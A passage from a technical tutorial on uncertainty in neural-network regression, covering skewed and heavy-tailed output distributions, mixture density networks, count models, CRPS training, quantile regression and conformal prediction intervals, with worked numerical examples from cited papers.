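where $\xi$ is a location and $\omega$ a scale. With $\alpha=0$ it is a normal distribution. Its skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean in units of the standard deviation, can never exceed about 1. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, so a skew-normal output cannot fit the waiting times however much data it gets.

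More flexible shapes start from a standard normal number $z$ and bend it. The sinh-arcsinh distribution sets

$$y=\xi+\eta\,\sinh\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{arcsinh}(z)+\epsilon}{\delta}\right).$$

The network outputs all four parameters. A positive $\epsilon$ skews the result upward, and a $\delta$ below 1 makes the tails heavier. With $\epsilon=0$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$, $z=1$ becomes 2.8 and $z=3$ becomes 19. The equation is easy to solve for $z$, so the loss has an exact formula.

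John Tukey's g-and-h transform uses the same idea with different functions. Given a location $\mu$ and a scale $\sigma$, the label is $y=\mu+\sigma\,T(z)$, where

$$T(z)=\frac{e^{gz}-1}{g}\;e^{hz^2/2}.$$

The first factor makes the distribution lopsided: with $g=0.5$, it maps $z=2$ to 3.44 but $z=-2$ only to −1.26. The second factor stretches both tails when $h$ is positive. With $h=0.1$, it multiplies both values by 1.22, giving 4.20 and −1.54. When $g$ and $h$ are both zero, $T(z)=z$ and the label is normal.

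Guillaumin and Efremova (2024), in *Tukey g-and-h neural network regression for non-Gaussian data*, trained networks to output $\mu$, $\sigma$, $g$ and $h$ for each input. The loss for one label takes three steps:

1. Subtract $\mu$ from the label and divide by $\sigma$.
2. Find the $z$ for which $T(z)$ equals this number.
3. Add $\log T'(z)+\log\sigma+\tfrac12z^2$, where $T'$ is the slope of the transform.

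The second step has no known formula, but $T$ always increases with $z$, so a binary search can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Software can't automatically compute a gradient through this search, so Guillaumin and Efremova derived the derivatives of the result by hand from the identity that defines it.

Suppose $\mu=5$, $\sigma=1$, $g=0.5$ and $h=0.1$, and the label is 9.2. The standardised residual is 4.2, which would be nearly impossible under a normal distribution with the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The search returns $z=2$, an ordinary deviation of two standard deviations. The loss is 3.4, compared with 8.8 for the normal distribution.

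The output $\mu$ is the median of this distribution, because $T(0)=0$ and the transform preserves order. In the example, the mean is 0.31 above the median. The variance is finite only if $h$ is below ½. With this distribution, it is wrong to read $\mu$ as the mean and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation, as one would with a Gaussian output.

Guillaumin and Efremova first simulated 40,000 points with a single input and let all four g-and-h parameters vary with it. A five-layer network recovered the four functions closely. A Gaussian network trained on the same data misplaced the peak wherever the noise was skewed, because it puts the peak at the mean, which is not where a skewed distribution peaks. The researchers then generated noise from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom changed with the input. The g-and-h family does not contain this distribution, but the g-and-h network still matched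 its shape and reached a lower loss than the Gaussian network.

They tested the method on real data by predicting yields of maize, wheat, rice and soybean around the world from latitude, longitude and year. The data covered 1981 to 2016, with 1986, 1996, 2006 and 2016 held out for testing. If the predicted distributions are right, the $z$ values of the test labels follow a standard normal distribution. These values came closer to it than the standardised residuals of the Gaussian network did. The comparison consists of plots without scores and has weaknesses that the authors partly concede. Misfits at different places can cancel in a pooled plot, and residuals at neighbouring places are clearly related. All the test years except 2016 also fall between training years at the same locations, which makes the task easier than predicting for a new region.

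Strong skew can make the usual prediction interval needlessly wide, because cutting off equal probability on each side leaves a long stretch of the thin tail inside the interval. One remedy is to search for the shortest interval that holds the required probability.

### Mixture density networks

All the distributions so far have a single peak (apart from a few extreme settings of the transforms). *Mixture Density Networks*, the 1994 report by Bishop, handles several peaks by adding normal distributions together:

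$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\,m_k(x),\,v_k(x)\big).$$

The network outputs a mean $m_k$, a variance $v_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$ for each of the $K$ components. An exponential keeps the standard deviations positive, and a softmax ensures that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the weighted sum of the component densities. With enough components, such a mixture can approximate any density arbitrarily closely.

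During training, the components share out each label. Component $k$ gets the share

$$s_k=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y;m_k,v_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(y;m_j,v_j)},$$

and the derivative with respect to its mean is $-s_k(y-m_k)/v_k$. This is the gradient of the Gaussian loss multiplied by the share, so a label far from a component but close to another barely moves the distant one.

In the earlier example, labels fall near −27 with probability 0.3 and near 27 with probability 0.7, with a standard deviation of 3 around each value. The best single Gaussian has an average negative log-likelihood of 4.63. A mixture of two Gaussians reaches 3.13 because it puts its probability where the labels are.

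Bishop's own example uses 1,000 evenly spaced values of $t$, with $x=t+0.3\sin(2\pi t)$ plus a little uniform noise. An ordinary network easily learned to predict $x$ from $t$. Predicting $t$ from $x$ is harder because three different values of $t$ are possible when $x$ is near the middle of its range. A network trained with squared error predicted their average, which is often not a possible value. A mixture network with three components and 20 hidden units found all three branches by varying the components' weights with $x$. Only one component has a noticeable weight at $x=0.2$ and $x=0.8$, and all three do at $x=0.5$. Five components gave almost the same result as three.

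The same thing happens with a robot arm. Bishop considered an arm with links of length 0.8 and 0.2 that can reach many points in two ways, elbow up or elbow down. Averaging the two sets of joint angles points the arm in the right direction but straightens it to its full length of 1, so it overshoots any closer target.

A robot needs a single answer from the mixture network's predicted distribution. Using the overall mean brings back the original problem of averaging different solutions. Bishop suggested using the mean of the component with the largest weight, which jumps from one branch of solutions to another as the input changes but stays close to real solutions.

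Mixtures also suit the corrupted labels from earlier, where 95% have a variance of 1 and 5% a variance of 100. Two components with the same mean represent this noise exactly. A label 4 away from the mean has a 94% probability of coming from the wide component. For a label 10 away, the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean has a size of about 0.1, compared with 10 for a Gaussian with a variance of 1. The corrupted labels aren't marked in advance, but the network can infer which they are well enough from the residuals.

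Truly heavy tails are harder for a normal mixture to fit, and Guillaumin and Efremova give this as a reason to prefer their transform. The tail of a normal mixture eventually falls off as fast as that of its widest component. To follow a t distribution further out, the network has to add wider and wider components, each learned from fewer labels. With 3 degrees of freedom, only about 3 labels in 1,000 lie beyond five standard deviations, and the network would have to learn the widest component's variance and weight from those.

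Variance collapse is also easier in a mixture network, because one component can centre on a single training label and shrink while the others fit the rest of the data. Hjorth (1999), in *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, fixed the centres and widths of the components before training, so the network learned only the weights. This rules out the collapse and allowed him to set the strength of the weight penalty from the training data by a Bayesian method. He distrusted early stopping here because the means, variances and weights are unlikely to be at their best at the same point in training. His method compared well with earlier results on a version of Bishop's problem and on wind speed and direction from satellite radar, though the predicted density can only be as fine as the fixed grid of components.

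### Learning the shape itself

A second network can learn the shape of the noise during training, which removes the need to choose a family of distributions. Jiefeng Li and colleagues did this in 2021 for human pose estimation, in which a network locates a person's joints in a photograph, and called the method residual log-likelihood estimation. The main network outputs a location and a scale for each joint, and a small extra network learns the density of the residual divided by the scale. The extra network is a normalising flow, a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a normal distribution, as Tukey's transform does with far fewer parameters.

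Learning a whole density from nothing is hard, particularly early on, when the main network depends on it for its gradients. Li and colleagues therefore start from a simple density $q$, such as a Laplace distribution, and let the flow learn only a correction factor $G$. With $\bar r=r/s$ for the standardised residual, the loss for a label is, up to a constant,

$$\log s-\log q(\bar r)-\log G(\bar r).$$

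The term with $q$ gives the main network a sensible gradient from the first step. In the paper's ablation, learning the correction worked much better than learning the whole density. The full method raised average precision on COCO, a standard photograph dataset, by 12.4 points over ordinary regression. It adds no running time at prediction, because only the location and scale are needed after training.

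All joints in all photographs share one learned shape, so there are plenty of labels to learn it from. However, only the location and scale can change from input to input. If the labels for hidden wrists are skewed and those for visible shoulders are symmetrical, a shared shape fits both somewhat poorly.

### Counts

Labels such as the number of cars in a photograph are whole numbers that cannot be negative. If a Gaussian network predicts a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, it puts 16% of its probability below zero. Its prediction intervals also tend to end between two whole numbers.

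The standard distributions for counts tie the variance to the mean. A Poisson output is a single number that is both the mean and the variance. A negative binomial has a separate parameter for the spread, but its variance can never be below its mean. So if the average count is 100 cars, both distributions imply a standard deviation of at least 10, even when the network can count the cars almost exactly.

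Young, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks*, use the double Poisson distribution, which has a mean $\mu$ and a second parameter $\gamma$ that makes the variance approximately $\mu/\gamma$. Their loss, rearranged, is

$$\gamma\left[\mu-y+y\log\frac{y}{\mu}\right]-\frac12\log\gamma .$$

The bracket is zero when $\mu=y$ and positive otherwise, so it takes the place of the squared residual. The derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $-(y-\mu)\gamma/\mu$, the residual divided by the variance, as in the Gaussian loss. Loss attenuation therefore carries over, and the neglect of hard regions presumably does too. Young and colleagues add a version of β-NLL to control the attenuation, and report better accuracy and calibration than the Poisson, negative binomial and Gaussian alternatives.

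### What a wrong shape costs

Wang and colleagues warned that a t likelihood generally converges on the wrong mean and variance if the noise is skewed. For the waiting times, whose true mean and standard deviation are both 10 minutes, a t output with 5 degrees of freedom and unlimited data converges on a location of 8.0 minutes and an implied standard deviation of 9.0. The loss gives the long waits less weight, as it would outliers, even though they belong in the mean.

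Steigerwald and Newey (1997), in *Asymptotic Bias for Quasi-Maximum-Likelihood Estimators in Conditional Heteroskedasticity Models*, showed that fitting with a wrong non-Gaussian likelihood still finds the right mean if both the noise and the assumed distribution are symmetrical. The predicted standard deviations are then all off by the same factor. A single constant fitted on held-out data would correct them, like the rescaling that Jordahn and colleagues used against variance collapse.

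The factor is the same everywhere only if the noise has the same shape everywhere. Wang and colleagues add this as a separate condition for the t distribution, requiring the fourth moment of the noise to stay proportional to the square of its variance. A t output with 5 degrees of freedom overstates the standard deviation by 11% on normal noise and understates it by 16% on t noise with 3 degrees of freedom. If a data set has normal noise in some regions and t noise with 3 degrees of freedom in others, the output makes both errors.

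If the noise is skewed and has the same shape at every input, the fitted location differs from the mean by a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, which is one fifth for the waiting times. Steigerwald and Newey show that adding a parameter for this offset corrects the mean. A network could use the same correction, with the offset estimated from held-out residuals. Without it, the bias is largest where the noise is largest, and more training data does not remove it.

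Richer families of distributions reduce the risk of assuming the wrong noise shape, but they need enough data to identify the right one. For a group of similar inputs with t noise, the true distribution has a higher average log-likelihood per label than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The difference is 0.195 at 3 degrees of freedom, 0.047 at 5 and 0.009 at 10. Evidence of about 20 to 1 in favour of the t distribution therefore requires roughly 15, 64 and 324 labels respectively, in just one region of the input space and with the parameters already known.

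So modeling a noise shape that is hard to detect also improves average likelihood only a little, and for many purposes one can ignore the shape. It matters for events beyond five standard deviations, where the competing shapes differ most and the data provide the least information.

### Training a Gaussian output with CRPS

It is also possible to keep the Gaussian output and change the score that trains it. The closed form of CRPS for a normal prediction is easy to differentiate. With $z=r/\sigma$ for the standardised residual, the derivatives are

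$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial m}=-\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma}=2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}.$$

When a Gaussian prediction is trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the derivatives of the loss for the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are both bounded. For a residual of 10 and $\sigma = 1$, the derivative for the mean has magnitude 1 and the derivative for $\sigma$ is −0.56. With the Gaussian loss, the corresponding values are 10 and −99.

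On the corrupted labels, a Gaussian output trained with CRPS learns a standard deviation of 1.10, close to the clean labels' value of 1, whereas the Gaussian loss gives 2.44. The user has to judge whether future labels will be clean. If they are, 1.10 is much better. If they contain the same share of bad labels, the CRPS model's two-standard-deviation interval covers 93.2% of them instead of the nominal 95.4%.

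CRPS may also reduce the neglect of hard regions. On the sine curve from the experiments by Seitzer and colleagues, the Gaussian loss gave a typical well-fitted point a gradient for the mean nearly 30 times as large as that of a typical misfitted one. Under CRPS, a point one standard deviation off has a gradient of size 0.68 in either region. For small errors the gradient is proportional to $r/\sigma$, the same weighting as β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$. Variance collapse remains possible, because the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is still 0.23 at $r=0$, so gradient descent keeps reducing $\sigma$.

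The robustness of CRPS makes it less efficient when the noise is normal. A large-sample calculation shows that it then needs about 5% more labels than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean equally well, and 24% more for the standard deviation. With skewed noise, CRPS shifts both outputs. The table shows the outputs that four losses would give on the waiting times with unlimited data.

| Output and loss | Location | Implied standard deviation |
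|---|---|---|
| True values (mean and standard deviation) | 10.0 min | 10.0 min |
| Gaussian output, Gaussian loss | 10.0 min | 10.0 min |
| Gaussian output, CRPS | 8.5 min | 7.9 min |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8.0 min | 9.0 min |
| Laplace | 6.9 min | 9.8 min |

The shift in the third row is consistent with CRPS being strictly proper. When the network can output only normal distributions, optimizing each score gives the normal distribution closest to the true one by that score's own measure of distance.

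Weather forecasters have faced this choice longest. They run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points, then correct the results statistically. In the standard Gaussian correction, the predicted mean is a linear function of the average of the runs, and the predicted variance is a linear function of their variance. This is equivalent to a network with mean and variance outputs, four parameters in total and no hidden layer. The method was first fitted by maximum likelihood, in 2004. In 2005 Tilmann Gneiting, Adrian Raftery and colleagues fitted it by minimising CRPS instead, and this became common practice because the forecasts were often better calibrated.

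Manuel Gebetsberger and colleagues examined the reason in 2018, using temperature forecasts. If the assumed distribution is right, both methods should converge on the same parameters, so a clear difference between them suggests that the distribution is wrong. The methods did differ under the Gaussian assumption. Switching to the heavier-tailed logistic and t distributions made the forecasts sharper and better calibrated, and nearly eliminated the difference. In simulations with the correct distribution, maximum likelihood was slightly more accurate.

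Their comparison also works as a test for neural networks. We can train the same Gaussian output once with each loss, using held-out data to guard against variance collapse. If the predicted standard deviations agree, the normal shape is probably adequate for everyday intervals. On the waiting times they would be 10 and 7.9 minutes, and the gap would show that the normal shape is wrong without our having to guess the right one.

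## Prediction intervals that assume no noise shape

Student's t outputs, mixture networks and Tukey's transform each replace one assumed noise shape with another. Someone who only needs an interval that contains 95% of the labels can avoid assuming a shape, either by training the network to output the two ends of the interval or by measuring on held-out labels how wide the intervals have to be. A variance output is useful for the second method.

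### Learning the two ends directly

The $\tau$-quantile of a distribution is the value that a share $\tau$ of the labels fall below, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Quantile regression trains a model to predict a quantile for each input. For a label $y$ and a prediction $q$, it uses the pinball loss:

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

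With $\tau=0.975$, a prediction one minute too low costs 0.975 and a prediction one minute too high costs 0.025. Raising $q$ a little increases the loss at rate $1-\tau$ for every label below it and reduces the loss at rate $\tau$ for every label above it. If $F(q)$ is the share of labels below $q$, the expected loss therefore changes at the rate

$$(1-\tau)F(q)-\tau\big(1-F(q)\big)=F(q)-\tau .$$

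This is negative when less than a fraction $\tau$ of the labels lie below $q$, positive when more do, and zero at the $\tau$-quantile, whatever the shape of the noise. Koenker and Bassett (1978) introduced the method for linear models in *Regression Quantiles*. At $\tau=0.5$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, which is why the Laplace loss finds the median.

For a 95% interval the network has two outputs, and training minimises the sum of the losses at $\tau=0.025$ and $\tau=0.975$. On the exponential waiting times with a mean of 10 minutes, the outputs converge on 0.25 and 36.9 minutes. The gradient depends only on which side of the prediction a label falls, so a wait of 6,000 minutes has the same effect on it as a wait of 60. On t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, quantile estimates converge at the usual rate, but variance estimates converge much more slowly.

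However, the ends of a wide interval depend on rare labels. With 100 similar waiting times, the large-sample standard error of the upper end is about 6 minutes, compared with 1 minute for the mean.

The loss does not stop the lower output from exceeding the upper one, a fault called quantile crossing. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, expected crossing to be rare when the quantiles are as far apart as 5% and 95%, and it was. Removing the crossings afterwards still shortened their networks' intervals by about 5%.

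Overfitting does more damage, because a network can reach zero loss by setting both outputs equal to each training label, which gives intervals of zero width. In tests by Romano and colleagues, 90% intervals from quantile networks covered 88.5% of new labels on average. They also cite a study in which the coverage of 95% intervals fell well below 50% under some training settings.

### Conformal prediction around a variance output

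Split conformal prediction corrects the width of a trained model's intervals on labels that the model has not seen. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators first proposed conformal prediction in 1999. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for a network that predicts a mean $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(x)$:

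1. Train the network on one part of the data, and keep $n$ other labels as a calibration set.
2. For each calibration label, compute the score $s=|y-m(x)|/\hat\sigma(x)$.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the share of labels that the intervals may miss. Call this score $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, predict the interval $m(x)\pm\hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$.

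With 99 calibration labels and 95% intervals, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest score, because $100\times0.95=95$. If $\hat q$ is 2.6 and the network predicts a standard deviation of 36 millimetres for a wall, the interval is plus or minus 94 millimetres, whereas assuming Gaussian noise would give plus or minus 71 millimetres.

Choosing the 95th-lowest score gives the interval a 95% chance of containing the new label, provided the new label's score and the 99 calibration scores come from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked, and the interval contains the new label exactly when its score is among the lowest 95.

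In general, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1},$$

where $C(x)$ is the interval and the upper bound requires that no two scores are equal. It holds for any network, however badly trained, and for any noise shape. It does require the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the calibration photographs show offices and the new ones show staircases, the guarantee no longer applies.

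The recipe needs at least 19 labels for a 95% interval and 999 for a 99.9% interval, because with fewer, the required position lies beyond the largest score. The probability in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and long-run coverage varies from one set to another. For a 95% interval, the standard deviation of this coverage is 2.2 percentage points with 99 labels and 0.7 with 999. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 labels for most purposes.

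Jordahn and colleagues correct variance collapse in a similar way, by multiplying all the variances by a single constant. They compute the constant from the average squared score, which a few extreme labels can dominate. The conformal multiplier is chosen by its rank among the scores, so extreme labels affect it less, but each coverage level needs its own multiplier.

### Average coverage and coverage at each input

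The guarantee applies only to marginal coverage, the average over all inputs. If the score is the plain residual $|y-m|$, every interval has the same width, and noisy inputs get too little coverage, as in the Kinect example. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) gives a case in which 80% intervals covered every label in a low-noise group but only 60% of the labels in a noisy one.

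Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee the right coverage at every input only if its intervals have infinite expected length. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts the proofs. The guarantee is so hard to meet because an input such as a photograph never recurs exactly, so no finite set of labels can rule out unusual noise at that input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median, and belongs to a line of work on guarantees that are stronger than average coverage but still attainable.

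Dewolf and colleagues show that dividing by a predicted standard deviation gives the right coverage at each input if the labels follow $y=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution everywhere. The scores then have the same distribution at every input, whether $\varepsilon$ is normal, exponential or anything else.

Conformal calibration gives valid intervals even if the predicted standard deviation is wrong by the same factor for every input and the predicted mean is off by a fixed fraction of the standard deviation. A t output makes exactly these errors when the noise shape differs from the assumed one but is the same for every input, so its intervals need no further correction after calibration.

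If the noise shape changes with the input, coverage becomes uneven. Suppose house prices have normal noise in half of all districts and exponential noise in the other half, and the network predicts every mean and standard deviation perfectly. For 99% intervals, the multiplier is 3.04. The intervals miss 0.24% of the prices in the normal districts and 1.8% in the exponential ones.

Using a separate multiplier for each group of inputs restores the coverage guarantee within each group, but every group then needs its own calibration labels. Dewolf and colleagues study a version called Mondrian conformal prediction, with groups formed by the size of the predicted noise. Coverage can still be uneven inside a group, as Deng and colleagues found among the scenes of a single data set.

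A poor score doesn't break the coverage guarantee but can make the intervals useless. Suppose the noise is normal but variance collapse has made the predicted standard deviations 100 times too small at a random 10% of inputs. To reach 95% coverage overall, the intervals have to cover half of the labels at those inputs, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 67. The intervals at the remaining 90% of inputs become 34 times too wide.

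### Skewed noise and symmetric intervals

The interval $m\pm\hat q\,\hat\sigma$ extends equally far above and below $m$, so it is wider than necessary when the noise is skewed. The table compares three intervals that each contain 95% of the labels, for a network that predicts everything perfectly. The noise is exponential with a standard deviation of 1, and the labels have a mean of 1 and cannot be below 0.

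| 95% interval | From | To | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric around the mean | −1.00 | 3.00 | 3.99 |
| Equal-tailed quantiles (2.5% and 97.5%) | 0.03 | 3.69 | 3.66 |
| Shortest possible | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The equal-tailed interval avoids impossible negative waits but has to extend higher, because it leaves out the shortest 2.5% of waits, where they are most densely packed.

One way to find the shortest interval is to learn many quantiles and pick the closest pair with the right coverage. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues, 2024) reports that this generally did worse in its experiments than learning two quantiles. Learning many quantiles is harder, and choosing the closest pair favours intervals that are too narrow by accident.

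Pouplin and colleagues propose learning the interval directly. The network outputs two endpoints, $a$ and $b$, and the loss uses $\kappa=(y-a)(y-b)$, which is negative exactly when the label $y$ lies between them. For a desired coverage $c$, the loss is $c\,\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is positive and $(c-1)\,\kappa$ when it is negative. They prove that the minimum of this loss has coverage $c$. The loss does not fix how the missed labels divide between the two sides of the interval.

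This loss alone does not find the shortest interval, though. At its minimum, the labels inside the interval have the same average as all the labels. For the exponential noise, that gives an interval from 0.04 to 4.77, wider than any in the table. Pouplin and colleagues add a penalty on width to make the intervals narrower, and they report narrower intervals than standard quantile regression on common benchmarks.

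Conformal prediction can also use a whole predicted distribution, such as the output of a mixture network. Angelopoulos and Bates describe using the negative of the predicted density at the label as the score, so the prediction set contains every value whose density is above a threshold. If the density has two peaks, the set can be two separate intervals that leave out the low-density values between them.

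Under certain conditions, this method gives the smallest prediction sets on average of any conformal method, but partly by covering noisy inputs less often. With exponential noise, doubling the standard deviation exactly doubles the share of missed labels.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues combined quantile regression with the conformal guarantee. Their method trains a network to predict a lower quantile $q_{lo}(x)$ and an upper quantile $q_{hi}(x)$, then gives each calibration label the score

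$$E=\max\big\{q_{lo}(x)-y,\;\;y-q_{hi}(x)\big\}.$$

The score is the distance from the label to the nearer end of the interval, positive if the label lies outside and negative if it lies inside. Suppose the network predicts a wait of 0.25 to 33 minutes. A label of 40 has a score of 7, and a label of 10 has a score of −9.75. The method takes the same ranked score as before, the 95th smallest of 99 for a 95% interval, and moves both ends outward by that amount. If that score is negative, the interval shrinks, which corrects intervals that are too wide.

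They tested 90% intervals on 11 data sets with 20 random splits of each. Lengths are in units of the average absolute label.

| Neural network method | Average length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, same width everywhere | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted error size | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Quantile regression alone | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |

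Conformalised quantile regression gave intervals 23% shorter than scaling did, and it beat the other conformal methods on 10 of the 11 data sets. However, the scaled method in this comparison used a second network, trained to predict the size of the first network's residuals on the training labels, rather than a variance output trained with the Gaussian loss. Romano and colleagues point out that overfitting makes those residuals too small, which is the problem that Nix and Weigend's data swap addresses.

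They also added 1 to every predicted error size, because this worked much better than adding nothing. The added 1 is as large as the average absolute label, so it must have made the interval widths much more uniform. The table is therefore weak evidence against a variance output fitted on held-out data.

Quantiles only partly solve the problem of skewed noise. They let the interval extend a different distance on each side, but with equal tails the best possible width on the exponential noise is still 3.66 instead of 3.00. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the misses divide between the two sides, and a variant that controls each side separately lengthened the intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. Finally, the correction adds the same amount at every input. For a depth network, a 20-millimetre correction would be large at 1 metre, where the Kinect's noise is 1.4 millimetres, and small at 5 metres.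 A variance output's correction multiplies the width instead, so it stays in proportion to the noise.

Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where possible, because a predicted standard deviation need not correspond to the quantiles of the labels. They add that variance outputs remain in use because they are easy to deploy and common software includes the Gaussian loss. A variance output also takes little compute, because one pass through the network gives both the mean and the scale. Changing from 90% to 99% intervals only requires using a different ranked score, while a pair of quantile outputs must be trained for each new level.

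The scale only has to be roughly proportional to the noise, since calibration sets the multiplier. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) compares these methods on simulated data for use in particle physics and likewise concludes that conformal calibration gives adaptive intervals when the underlying model predicts how the noise varies.

### When the calibration labels are noisy

The guarantee applies to a new label, including its noise. Users often want an interval for the true value instead, such as the real distance to a wall. Suppose a network predicts that distance perfectly, but its calibration labels are Kinect measurements at 5 metres. If the noise is normal, conformal prediction returns 95% intervals of about plus or minus 71 millimetres. These intervals always contain the true distance but are far wider than necessary.

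Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* that if noise in the calibration labels tends to make the scores larger, the intervals cover the true values at least as often as intended. This holds, for example, when the added noise is symmetric around zero, the true values at each input have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and every interval contains the true median. The size of the noise may depend on the input.

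They tested this on photographs that about 200 people had rated for beauty. The average of all the ratings served as the true value, and the average of ten randomly chosen ratings as the noisy label. Intervals calibrated on the noisy labels were wider and covered the true values too often.

Noise that is biased or that shrinks the spread of the labels can instead make intervals cover the true values too rarely. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, an earlier version of the same work, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) simulated several kinds of noise in both the training and calibration labels. Coverage of the true values stayed at or above the 90% target with normal noise, very heavy-tailed noise and skewed noise with a mean of zero. It fell below the target when the noise was always positive, and when it pulled labels toward their overall average, as cautious raters might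 do. Positive noise no longer pushed coverage below the target when only the calibration labels were noisy.

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) try to remove the excess width. They start from the ordinary score of a variance output and its multiplier $\hat q$, then look for a smaller multiplier whose intervals still cover 90% of the true values. For a trial multiplier $q$, let $M^{c}_q(\ell,y)$ be the probability that an interval contains the value $\ell$ when the true value is $y$, times the density of $y$. The share of true values covered is the integral of $M^{c}_q(\ell,\ell)$ over $\ell$.

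The calibration data show only the version for noisy labels, $M^{n}_q(\ell,\tilde y)$. If the noise has a known density $k$, the two are related by

$$M^{n}_q(\ell,\tilde y)=\int M^{c}_q(\ell,y)\,k(\tilde y-y)\,dy ,$$

so the noise blurs the function that the method needs. The method undoes the blur numerically, a step called deconvolution, and computes the coverage of the true values. It lowers $q$ in steps of 0.05 until this coverage drops below 90%, then goes back one step.

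The deconvolution requires the size of the noise, which can also be estimated from the variance output. A network trained on noisy labels with the Gaussian loss learns the variance of the true value at each input plus the noise variance $\sigma^2$. If the true value hardly varies at some inputs, the predicted variance there is almost entirely noise variance. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate the noise by averaging the lowest 1% of predicted variances over the training set. In units of the standard deviation of the true labels, the estimates were 0.205 for noise of 0.2 and 0.314 for noise of 0.3.

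They tested the method on predicting people's ages from chest X-rays and from hand images, with normal noise of 0.2 added to the calibration labels. Here they supplied the correct noise level instead of estimating it:

| Images | Calibration | Multiplier | Coverage of true ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Clean labels | 2.48 | 90.0% |
| Chest | Noisy labels | 3.73 | 96.1% |
| Chest | Noisy labels, corrected | 2.53 | 90.6% |
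| Hand | Clean labels | 2.40 | 90.1% |
| Hand | Noisy labels | 3.31 | 94.1% |
| Hand | Noisy labels, corrected | 2.42 | 90.1% |

The correction also worked on chest X-rays when the training labels were noisy and the method estimated the noise level, with coverage of 90.0% and 90.5% at the two noise levels. The multipliers are safer to compare than the paper's interval lengths. All the methods use the same predicted standard deviations, so equal multipliers should give equal lengths, but in one case the paper lists lengths of 0.66 and 0.72 for the same multiplier of 2.33.

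This method relies on the Gaussian assumption again, because its estimate of the noise level assumes that both the noise and the true values at each input are normal. The experiments use only normal noise, rounded to whole months or years. The noise must also have the same size everywhere. For the Kinect, the lowest predicted variances would come from the nearest walls, so the method would also assume noise of a millimetre or two at 5 metres and leave most of the intervals' excess width in place. Overestimating the noise is riskier, as coverage on the chest X-rays fell to 88.5% when the assumed level was 0.25 instead of 0.2.

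A small set of accurate calibration labels makes all of these assumptions unnecessary. The training labels can still be noisy, because the guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained. If a depth camera has no systematic error, averaging many frames of the same wall would give accurate labels, and 99 of them are enough for a valid 95% interval.

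## What the predicted variance measures in practice

A network's predicted variance includes the errors of its predicted mean as well as random error in the labels, and some label errors add nothing to it. Conformal calibration gives valid intervals whatever the variance consists of, but someone choosing between a better sensor and a bigger model, or deciding which labels to check by hand, needs to know where the variance comes from.

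### What the second output mixes in

Misfit alone can produce a large predicted variance. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) drew 5,000 points without noise from the curve $y = x + \sin 4x + \sin 13x$ between −1 and 2. A model that predicted the straight line $y=x$ would have an average squared residual of 0.97, so its best constant variance would also be 0.97. When they trained networks too small to fit the curve, the variance output tracked the networks' errors.

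Missing inputs have the same effect. *CAAL* predicts properties of airborne particles, such as toxicity, from routine readings of pollution and weather. Two days with the same readings can have particles of quite different composition, and this difference adds to the predicted variance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a very small example. Each option $a$ between 0 and 1 has the value $a$ if $a$ is below 0.8. Above that, its value is $2a$ or 0, depending on a coin flip that is not among the model's inputs. At $a=0.9$ the value is 1.8 or 0, with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.81. If the coin flip were an input, the variance would be zero.

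Annotators are often the missing input. Suppose two people grade the same kind of essay, one always 2 points too high and the other always 2 points too low, and each grades half of the essays. The average grade is right, and the disagreement adds 4 to the variance. More generally, if a share $p$ of the labels sits $d$ units above the rest, the variance rises by

$$p(1-p)\,d^2,$$

which is 4 for $p=\tfrac12$ and $d=4$. If the data set records who graded each essay and the network gets that as an input, it can learn each grader's habit, and the 4 disappears.

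### Errors that leave no trace

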